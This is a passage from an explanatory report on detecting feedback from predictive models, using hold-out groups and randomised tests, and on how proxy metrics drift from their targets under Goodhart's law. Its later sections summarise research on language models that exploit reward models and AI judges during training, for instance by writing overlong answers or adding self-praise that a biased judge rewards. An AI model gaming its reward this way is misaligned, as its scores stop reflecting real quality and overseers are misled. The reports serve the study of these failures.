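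The effect on men was tiny and clicks were rare, so it took a great deal of data to find. When the researchers drew repeated samples from the men's data, the test detected the effect in 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. It did better on samples with equal numbers of clicks and non-clicks, but an organisation can only balance its data this way once it knows the outcomes, so balancing would not reduce the number of people it has to treat at random. The example also tested the effect of page position rather than of a prediction, so it shows that the statistics work on real data, but not that any model influenced what it predicted.

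The random test can run before launch, while an organisation is still collecting training data. Adam and colleagues proposed a method that monitors a live model for feedback by checking whether the share of actual positives it catches has changed since training. In simulations by Gower-Winter and Krempl, the random test gave more consistent results using a tenth of the data. But they had to rebuild the other method from a written description, and their simulated feedback affected only misclassified cases, which leaves that method little to detect when the model is accurate.

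The test also compares only averages. If a "high risk" label pushed some borrowers into default but kept equally many others out of it by prompting them to budget more carefully, the two rates would match and the test would show no effect. A positive result is therefore good evidence of an effect, but a negative result is weaker evidence that there is none. Results also take a year, and a lender that repeats the test to see whether the effect has changed needs the usual guard against false alarms.

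### Alternating predictions in a checkerboard

Predictions can also change who turns up next, for example when brokers stop sending the lender the kinds of people it declines. An earlier paper from the same group, *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, describes a test for this effect. The test divides one input, such as income, into bands and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, in a checkerboard pattern. It swaps the predictions every time a set number of cases, called the trial length, has passed.

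Suppose the lender approves everyone in odd-numbered income bands for a month and declines everyone in even-numbered ones, then does the reverse. If approvals attract similar applicants, each band will grow in the months when the lender approves it and shrink in the others. A recession could also change the mix of incomes, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse every time the lender swapped its rule. The method measures how the mix changes during each trial and tests whether the change depends on which predictions were in force.

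In simulations of 100,000 cases, longer trials detected more feedback because the feedback had time to develop. Sudden outside changes did little damage unless they came more often than the swaps. A gradual outside change can still mislead the test if a cluster of cases drifts from one band into the next during a trial.

False alarms are a bigger weakness than the paper suggests. It describes a false-detection rate of 0% to 20% as promising, but the tests used a significance level of 1%, so a rate anywhere near 20% means the method does not control false alarms as intended.

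The method also works less well alongside a live model. Detection fell noticeably even when a simple model with a fixed cut-off handled only a quarter of the cases. The model's decisions had pushed the population towards a stable mix, so it changed little afterwards. An organisation should therefore run the test early, before its system has had much influence.

The researchers also added artificial feedback to real datasets. They detected nearly all the effects except the weakest in 4,269 loan applications, but none in credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. No one has yet shown that the method works on feedback that arose naturally. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, and few lenders could justify declining good applicants for a month because their incomes fell in a particular band.

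### Keeping a hold-out group

A hold-out group is a random set of cases that an organisation handles without the system, or under an older version. It shows what would have happened otherwise, so it can separate feedback from outside change. Suppose the lender starts charging variable-income borrowers more, but keeps a random group of them at the ordinary interest rate. These are invented default rates:

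| | Hold-out group | Borrowers charged more |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 10% |
| A year later | 12% | 16% |

Default rose by two percentage points among borrowers the policy did not affect, so the economy or some other outside change probably explains that part of the increase. The remaining four points are the effect of charging more under current conditions, and the same interest rate might do less harm in a better economy. The estimate is rough if the hold-out group is small. With 500 borrowers, the group's true default rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 15%.

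*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes retraining medical models only on hold-out groups. Its main example is ASPRE, a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. A model retrained on those women would learn that their risk factors are less dangerous than they are, and fewer women like them would then get aspirin.

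The hospital has to select the hold-out group at random beforehand. It cannot solve the problem by training on women who had a score but received no aspirin, because doctors chose not to treat them, often for reasons that also affect their risk.

A larger hold-out group gives a better new model but leaves more women without a score. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated that the best size was 10,271, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval about 8,100 to 12,400). A second method gave 13,313. They advise choosing a group that is too large over one that is too small, because too small a group can increase total harm faster. The estimates rely on published figures and synthetic data because the patient records are not public.

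They also prove that, with hold-out groups, the total cost can grow more slowly than the population. If the population grows eightfold and the hospital updates its model more often, the total cost rises only about fourfold. If the hospital never updates the model, or retrains it on patients whom the score has affected, the cost rises at least eightfold. The proof assumes that risks drift gradually and that a model's error shrinks towards zero with enough data, though a real model's error may not.

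A system can still affect people in the hold-out group indirectly. Doctors who use a score for months may learn which patients it rates as high risk, and then treat similar patients in the hold-out group differently. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this a minor problem for retraining, since lasting changes in doctors' habits are part of the conditions the retrained model will work in. It matters more for attribution, because it makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the system's effect. The remedy is cluster randomisation, in which whole clinics or teams work either with the score or without it.

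An ordinary hold-out group also cannot show that a system is driving people away. If brokers stop referring people with variable incomes to the lender, those people will be missing from both groups, because the lender never gets to assign them to either. To detect this, the lender must randomise brokers or regions instead of individual applicants.

### Random approvals and logged probabilities

In the previous section, the model estimated one group's default rate at 13%, when the true rate was 8%. Approving some of these applicants at random could correct the estimate, but with 50 approvals the lender would expect only four defaults, too few to draw a conclusion. It would need about 470 loans for an 80% chance of showing that the group's default rate is below the 12% limit. About 38 of those loans would default at a rate of 8%, or 61 at the model's 13%.

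Random approvals show how declined applicants would repay, but not whether being declined harms them. To learn that, the lender would have to follow the applicants it turned down, for example through their credit files.

The chance of approval can differ between borrowers, as long as the lender records it. Suppose the lender gives the ordinary interest rate to a random 10% of its riskiest borrowers and 50% of its moderately risky ones. The riskiest borrowers will then be underrepresented among those paying the ordinary rate. The lender can restore the original mix by counting each of the riskiest borrowers in that group ten times and each moderately risky one twice. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It fails for anyone who had no chance of the other decision, and very small chances produce large weights that let a few borrowers dominate the result.

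*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Follow-up appointments that keep high-risk patients out of hospital make the model's warnings look like false alarms. Drugs that prevent heart attacks have the same effect on predictions of heart attacks.

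The researchers simulated a sudden worsening in the model's predictions under 12 sets of conditions. A simple monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up raised an alarm fastest in some cases and was among the slowest in others. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the problem affected patients who received follow-up, because it gave follow-up to more patients than doctors otherwise would. When the problem affected patients without follow-up, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer of them.

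Another monitor checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, given the care they received. It needed no weights, was consistently the most powerful of the methods that allowed for follow-up, and did about as well without randomisation as with it. Without randomisation, however, it depends on the records including everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

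### Running the old model beside the new one

After retraining, the lender can keep the old model and use it to score new applicants without affecting decisions. Suppose the old model approved 70% of last year's applicants and would approve 66% of this year's, while the retrained model approves 58%. Of the 12-point fall in the approval rate, four points come from a change in the applicants and eight from retraining.

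This takes almost no effort, but it does not show why the applicants changed. The lender's own decisions may have discouraged some people from applying. It also cannot show which model is better for the applicants on whom the two models disagree, because only those the new model approves get loans.

The lender can measure the effect of retraining by letting the old model decide for a random share of applicants and comparing outcomes. This doesn't measure the effect of using a model at all, since the old model may have caused feedback of its own. Applicants assigned to the old model may get worse decisions if it has gone out of date. The lender must also keep their records out of later training data. Otherwise the new model will learn from loans that only the old model would have made, and the comparison will no longer show what would have happened if the new model had been retrained only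 on its own decisions.

### Is it right to withhold a useful prediction?

Lenders can often randomise in the customer's favour, but a hospital with a hold-out group withholds information that might help the patients in it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the objections. Doctors should use whatever helps their patient, and a patient would reasonably expect them to. A randomised trial is usually acceptable because experts do not know which treatment is better, whereas a hold-out group makes sense only if the score is thought to be useful.

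Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out group. Without one, the score becomes less accurate for everybody. A hold-out group limits the harm to the few patients who go without a score, and they can still have every treatment and be assessed by their doctors in the usual way. This argument is based on total harm across the population, so it will not persuade someone who thinks a doctor's duty to each patient comes first. The researchers acknowledge that it fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable.

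Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Cluster randomisation gives all patients at a clinic the same care, but the comparison is then between clinics that differ in other ways.

Chislett and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the hold-out proposal, conclude that the answer depends on the model. They compare two:

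- SPARRA estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors treat it as one factor among many, so going without it probably does little immediate harm, and a hold-out group may be defensible.
- The Epic Sepsis Model updates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. Withholding an alert could cost a life, and patients this ill are in no position to consent, so a hold-out group would be wrong.

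Accurate retraining often matters most where withholding a score is most dangerous. The best time to start a hold-out group is at launch, when nobody yet knows whether the score helps and randomising is as justified as in any trial. Chislett and colleagues mention a trial in Wales in which practices received a model for predicting emergency admissions at different times, in random order. Every practice eventually got the score, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Starting a hold-out group later is harder. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, which describes an update to SPARRA, notes that Scottish doctors already see the previous version's scores and may act on them.

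### When randomisation is not possible

Without randomisation, an organisation has to find similar cases that received different predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that recording the predictions is not enough in general. If a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, the effect of the prediction is mixed up with the effect of the inputs.

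They also show that the two can sometimes be separated when predictions fall into a few categories. Suppose the lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers who score above 8%. Borrowers who score 7.9% and 8.1% are almost the same but pay different rates. If default rises smoothly with the score except for a jump at 8%, the higher interest rate probably caused the jump. The lender learns about the effect only for borrowers near the cut-off, not for those who score 11%. The method fails if something else changes at 8%, such as how often staff phone the borrower.

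For borrowers further from the cut-off, the lender could compare people with the same recorded inputs who were charged different rates because staff applied the rules differently. This relies on the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome, which Feng and colleagues stress cannot be checked from the data. The assumption would fail if, for example, a loan officer waived the higher rate for people who seemed reliable. The method also needs decisions to vary enough, and they vary less when staff trust an accurate model and follow it closely.

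A hospital that can't withhold a score may still be able to randomise encouragement to use it. Feng and colleagues suggest such "encouragement designs", which might remind some randomly chosen doctors to look at the score. Every doctor can still see it, but if the reminder changes how often they use it, comparing patients' outcomes between the reminded doctors and the rest shows the effect of using it. The reminder changes only some doctors' behaviour, so the study needs many more patients than one that withholds the score.

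### A test for the lender

The lender suspects that its higher interest rate causes defaults, that its 9% approval rule turns away people who would repay, and that the rule discourages people with variable incomes from applying. It can test all three suspicions with one experiment.

The lender randomly chooses 20 of its 40 brokers and tells them it will accept their applicants up to the old limit of 12%, while the other 20 stay under the 9% rule. When an applicant from one of the first 20 brokers scores between 9% and 12% and passes the usual affordability check, the lender approves the loan and flips a coin to choose between the ordinary interest rate and a higher one. Nobody pays more than they would have before the rule changed.

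| What the lender wants to know | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Whether the higher interest rate causes defaults | Default within 12 months at the higher and ordinary rates |
| Whether the 9% rule turns away people who would repay | Default at the ordinary rate and the 12% limit |
| Whether the 9% rule discourages applicants | Share of variable-income applicants from each set of brokers |

If 10% of borrowers default at the ordinary rate and 15% at the higher one, the lender needs about 690 borrowers at each rate. With 500 suitable applicants a month, it can recruit them in just under three months, and it will have the last outcomes a year later. It should expect about 69 defaults at the ordinary rate and 104 at the higher one. The 35 extra defaults would harm people, so the lender should monitor the difference with a test that stays valid however often it checks the results, and stop charging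 the higher rate as soon as the evidence is clear.

The comparison between brokers is less precise because each broker's applicants have a lot in common, so the lender effectively has 40 observations, however many people apply. The lender can improve the comparison by measuring how each broker's share has changed since before the test. Brokers may also pass applicants to one another. If someone with a variable income moves from a broker under the 9% rule to one under the 12% rule, the first broker's share falls and the second's rises, and the lender will overestimate how many people its rule drives away. Recording where each applicant first asked for a loan would reveal some of these moves.

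For every application, the lender logs the model version, the score, the broker's group, the probability of assigning each interest rate and the rate the borrower got. After the test ends, it keeps giving the ordinary rate to a random 5% of the borrowers it would otherwise charge more, because the effect it measured may change with the economy.

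## How a proxy metric comes apart from its target

The lender's experiment with brokers would show how its decisions affect default within 12 months. But default is only a proxy for the lender's target of sound, affordable lending. If default stops reflecting whether the lender meets that target, the lender can measure default perfectly and still not notice that its customers are worse off.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

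Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 article on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in circulation. If it then restricts the money supply to hold down spending, people may find other ways to pay, and the pattern may disappear. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart as later calling the law "a throwaway line in a speech".

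The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point as early as 1969. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell applied this to schools, where aiming at test scores makes them a worse measure of what pupils know and also harms the teaching.

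The best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", from *'Improving ratings'*, anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. Here "target" means a score that people have to reach, whereas elsewhere in this report it means the underlying aim.

Goodhart's remark is about a statistical relationship, which can fail without anybody cheating. Campbell's is about people with something to gain, and he adds that the activity being measured can itself get worse. Strathern's covers any measure and is the most absolute. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern wrote that the measure stops being good. In practice, a proxy that has weakened a little may still be worth using.

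### Four ways the link can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind comes from luck and measurement error. Suppose the lender wants to send more business to whichever of its 40 brokers has the fewest defaults. Each broker arranged 100 loans last year, and all have the same true default rate of 6%. The broker with the best record will usually have had only one or two defaults, through luck, and should expect about six in its next 100 loans.

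Extremal failures happen when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between proxy and target. Among the lender's past borrowers, people with smaller debts were more likely to repay. If the lender then seeks applicants with no debts, it will find some who are careful with money and others to whom nobody has been willing to lend. A rule can fail in this way because it was always too simple, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the second cause is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

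In a causal failure, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not improve the target. The lender did this when it began collecting instalments on payday, which reduced defaults without making the loans more affordable. This can happen even when people correctly understood the original relationship between proxy and target, because the intervention changes that relationship.

Adversarial failures involve other people with their own aims. Suppose the lender pays brokers a bonus for every borrower who reaches month 12 without defaulting. A broker could lend struggling customers just enough to get through the year, and they would then default in month 14. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to claim a reward for dead ones. Applicants can also exploit a measure when no bonus is involved, for instance by moving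 money between their own accounts so that the lender's software counts it as income.

These mechanisms often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection is fair, since no relationship collapses in the broker example. But the categories are still useful because they call for different responses. The lender can correct for luck by estimating how much of a broker's record is noise and discounting it. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as the easiest to beat. It warns that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. The lender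 can't fix payday collection or the brokers' bonus with such a discount, and has to change what it does.

### The simplest case in numbers

Suppose every applicant has a true ability to repay, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The lender cannot see this target. It sees a proxy:

proxy = target + noise

The noise is independent of the target and also has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If both are normally distributed, then for an applicant with a given proxy value,

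expected target = proxy × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise)) = proxy / 2

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this as optimisation effort being split between the target and the noise in proportion to their variances. The top 1% of applicants by proxy average 3.8 on the proxy but only 1.9 on the target. If the lender could rank applicants by the target, the top 1% would average 2.7 on the target.

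Suppose a second proxy is exact for all but one applicant in 1,000. For that applicant, the income software counts transfers between accounts as salary and adds 10 to the result. These errors are unrelated to the applicant's true ability to repay. The table compares the two proxies.

| Share of applicants selected | Normal noise: average proxy | Normal noise: average target | Rare large errors: average target | Average target if the lender could rank by it |
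|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

With normally distributed noise in the proxy, stricter selection always improves the target, though by less than the proxy indicates. The proxy with rare errors does better than this one until the lender selects only the top 0.1%. At that point the lender selects everyone because of an error, and the average target is the same as if it had chosen at random.

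Ordinary accuracy checks would favour the wrong proxy. Across all applicants, the proxy with rare errors has a correlation of 0.95 with the target, compared with 0.71 for the proxy with normal noise. Checking only selected applicants can also mislead, by making the correlation seem to have weakened when nothing has changed. Among the top 1% by the proxy with normal noise, its correlation with the target is only about 0.30, because these applicants have similar proxy values and most of the remaining differences in the target are unrelated to the proxy.

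Noise is heavy-tailed when extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. In the example, all the errors are the same size, so still stricter selection would eventually favour the better applicants among those with errors. With heavy-tailed noise, there are always larger errors to find. A higher proxy value is then more likely to be the result of an error, and the gain in the target can shrink towards zero.

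*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for language models trained to score well on a learned measure. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Even with this penalty, if the measure's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the original. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the best model arbitrarily useful.

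Optimising a measure can also be worse for the goal than not optimising at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines whether the weak or strong version applies. In the lender's example, the selected applicants could be worse on average than applicants as a whole only if the errors were connected to the target, for example because people in financial trouble move money between accounts more often.

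### A proxy that was wrong from the start

Some proxies fail even when no one is optimising for them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The software predicted each patient's medical costs over the following year as a proxy for how much care they needed. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme.

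The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

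A simulated correction replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the fault well when it says the system was "competently predicting the wrong thing", but it goes too far in saying that a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%, because a retrained model would not necessarily reach that figure.

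The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the predicted outcome to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

Unequal access to care had already made cost an unreliable measure of need in the historical records, so the software would have made the same mistake on its first day. The mistake did not depend on anyone manipulating costs or on the link between cost and need weakening under pressure, so a chart of that link over time could have stayed flat.

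An organisation can find a mismatch between a proxy and its target before launch by comparing the proxy with a separate measure of the target for each group of people the system affects. More data on the proxy alone will not reveal the mismatch. A proxy that becomes less accurate over time could still pass this comparison at launch, so the organisation has to repeat the comparison, especially after changing how it pursues the proxy.

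The hypothetical lender has both problems. Even at launch, default was an incomplete measure of harm because some borrowers were repaying only by missing other bills or borrowing again. Payday collection then further weakened the link between default and harm. The lender could have found the first problem with a survey at launch, but would need a later survey to find the second.

### When the proxy is itself a model

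Developers of language models often cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a learned proxy, and the language model can exploit errors in them.

Gao and colleagues published early measurements of this effect in 2022. Because collecting human judgements is expensive, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers from a language model, and reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to score higher. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept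 rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Quality, relative to the start, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. For best-of-n, the first formula gives a peak at d = α/(2β) and no remaining gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the proxy more robust.

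Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in the target, because with such noise the target always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and the language model eventually writes answers far longer than anyone wants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

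Developers can collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as they go. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this slows over-optimisation but brings diminishing gains. In Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round.

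Later work has measured how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in quality that grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. For best-of-n, that means the number of answers worth choosing from grows at most in proportion to the data. The gain itself grows much more slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling what 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion.

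Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best quality achieved, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the experiment supports steeply diminishing returns more strongly than it supports the exact formula.

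### Judges with checklists

Many developers now use an AI judge to mark each answer against a checklist, or rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three more capable models then marked the same answers.

With the weak judge, training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and levelled off. Among the criteria that this judge newly marked as met on medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the training and panel scores moved closely together.

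The checklist remained flawed even with a better judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for things an answer should contain, such as particular facts or warnings, and only 9% was for errors and other things to avoid. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

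This failure falls between a wrong proxy and a decaying one. The checklist was incomplete from the start, but the omission did little harm until training rewarded the model for exploiting it, so checking the original model's answers could have missed the problem. The evidence is limited because the final assessors were also AI models and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount. Such a bias cannot explain a judge's score that rises while true quality falls, so a growing gap between the two suggests that the model is learning to exploit the judge.

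Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers containing self-praise, to see when a model trained with that judge would begin to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. It usually started earlier when answers with the favoured feature also tended to be good, perhaps because training reinforced the two together. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a feature isn't safe to reward just because it is associated with success early on.

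On a test of medical answers, the original model scored 42.8. Training it with the ordinary judge raised the score to 47.4, while training it instead with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered the score to 36.1.

### Why many proxies keep working

The experiments do not support a literal reading of Strathern's wording, which would rule out managing anything by a measure. In Gao and colleagues' work, optimising the proxy first improved quality, then reduced it. The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study kept agreeing with the panel about the checklist. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight settings, the model never exploited the bias, though longer training might have changed that. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails, the favourable case in their theory, but they caution that heavy tails are common elsewhere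 and could appear in future rewards.

A proxy is more likely to fail when an organisation selects only the highest scorers and has little evidence about such extreme cases. A lender that approves 70% of applicants lends mostly to the kinds of people already in its records, so even a noisy score helps. If it offers its largest loans only to the top 0.1%, a few misread bank statements can decide who gets them. A proxy is also safer when it covers the main ways the target can get worse, and when nobody who can influence the proxy gains by doing so.

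How much a proxy improves is a poor guide to the danger. Payday collection cut the lender's default rate by only two percentage points, yet it nearly doubled the share of borrowers in difficulty. If the lender had halved its default rate by offering smaller loans with lower instalments, its borrowers would probably have found it easier to pay their other bills too.

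## Checking whether a proxy still tracks its target

To find out whether its loans are affordable, the lender has to ask borrowers or look into their finances. That costs too much to do for everyone, so it takes a random sample at fixed intervals. Suppose that every quarter it surveys 400 borrowers who took out loans a year earlier. It counts people as in difficulty if they missed another bill or borrowed again to keep up, and compares the answers with its default records. These are invented rates from before and after it began collecting instalments on payday:

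| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default within 12 months | 6% | 4% |
| In difficulty, all borrowers | 10% | 18% |
| In difficulty, borrowers who defaulted | 67% | 75% |
| In difficulty, borrowers who did not default | 6% | 16% |

The last row is the most useful to follow over time. It shows what share of the loans the lender counts as successes went badly for the borrower, and that share has more than doubled. The lender can only calculate it by surveying borrowers who appear to be fine. Naveed and colleagues similarly recommend that teams using monitors of any kind check some cases that raised no alarm as well as those that did.

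### How many people to ask

The standard error of a share p in a random sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share near 50%, that is 2.5 percentage points with 400 people and 1.25 points with 1,600.

Suppose half of borrowers say they could pay an unexpected £200 bill, and the share then falls to 47%. Even if the lender knew the original 50% exactly, a survey of 400 people would detect the fall only about 22% of the time, and a survey of 1,600 about 67% of the time. If the original figure also came from a survey of the same size, the chances would drop to 14% and 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the lender would need about 4,400 people in each survey.

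The rise in difficulty from 10% to 18% is much easier to see, and two surveys of 400 would detect it about 90% of the time. If the rise were gradual, though, no two neighbouring quarters would differ by much. The lender should therefore compare each survey with the first as well as the previous one.

A large sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Borrowers, by contrast, might avoid talking to their lender when they are short of money. If the true rate of difficulty rose from 10% to 18%, but those in difficulty began to answer half as often as everyone else, the survey would still show about 10%. Weighting the answers can correct for differences that the lender has on record, such as age or income, but not for unrecorded ones such as embarrassment. Checking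 a few credit files for missed bills would show whether the people who didn't reply were worse off.

The wording of the question has to stay the same too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the experience of seven online platforms. Several participants had found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Others struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room to see an improvement.

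### Why improving a good predictor can fail

Even after the switch to payday collection, borrowers who default are almost five times as likely to be in difficulty as those who don't, so default still predicts difficulty well. Yet difficulty rose even though the lender reduced default.

Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that a surrogate must pass two tests. Patients who do well on the surrogate should also do well on the final outcome, and treatments that improve the surrogate should improve the final outcome by a predictable amount. Records of individual patients are enough for the first test, but the second requires several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome.

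A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how a treatment will affect their outcomes. In some breast cancer patients, drug treatment before surgery leaves no detectable cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this response later had relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of other patients. But a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. By contrast, in eight trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, the effect on survival without a relapse explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

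Buyse and colleagues give three reasons for such failures, and each could apply to the lender:

- The treatment may affect the final outcome by another route. Payday collection takes money that borrowers would have used for other bills.
- A third factor may influence both measures. Low income makes people more likely to default and more likely to miss other bills, and preventing the default does not raise their income.
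- People may act on the surrogate. Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients who respond poorly, which can hide the difference between two drugs. If the lender offers debt advice to everyone who misses an instalment, payday collection means that fewer struggling borrowers get the advice.

HDL, or "good" cholesterol, is a well-known case. People with low HDL have more heart disease, but *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease* says genetic studies and trials suggest that low HDL is a marker of other problems and not a cause of the disease. Lincoff and Nicholls (2017) led a trial of evacetrapib, a drug that raises HDL. NEJM Journal Watch reports that HDL rose by 133% with the drug and 2% with a placebo, yet 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on the placebo had a heart attack or another outcome included in the trial's main measure. The lack of benefit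 is more surprising because the drug also cut "bad" LDL cholesterol by 31%.

A trial that finds an effect on a surrogate but not on the final outcome does not always discredit the surrogate, because effects on the final outcome are often harder to detect. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancers but only a 37% chance of detecting one on cancer deaths. Many trials would therefore find an effect on advanced cancers but not on deaths, even if the surrogate were valid.

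A surrogate that passes can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival in an analysis of ten early trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments had become available for patients whose disease had worsened, so delaying that point mattered less. The early trials were small, with 1,744 patients between them, but the fall is too large for their size alone to explain.

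To check its own proxy, the lender would measure both default and difficulty in every randomised test. Smaller loans and payday collection might each cut default by two points, while difficulty falls in one test and rises in the other. Two such results would show that a lower default rate alone can't justify a change.

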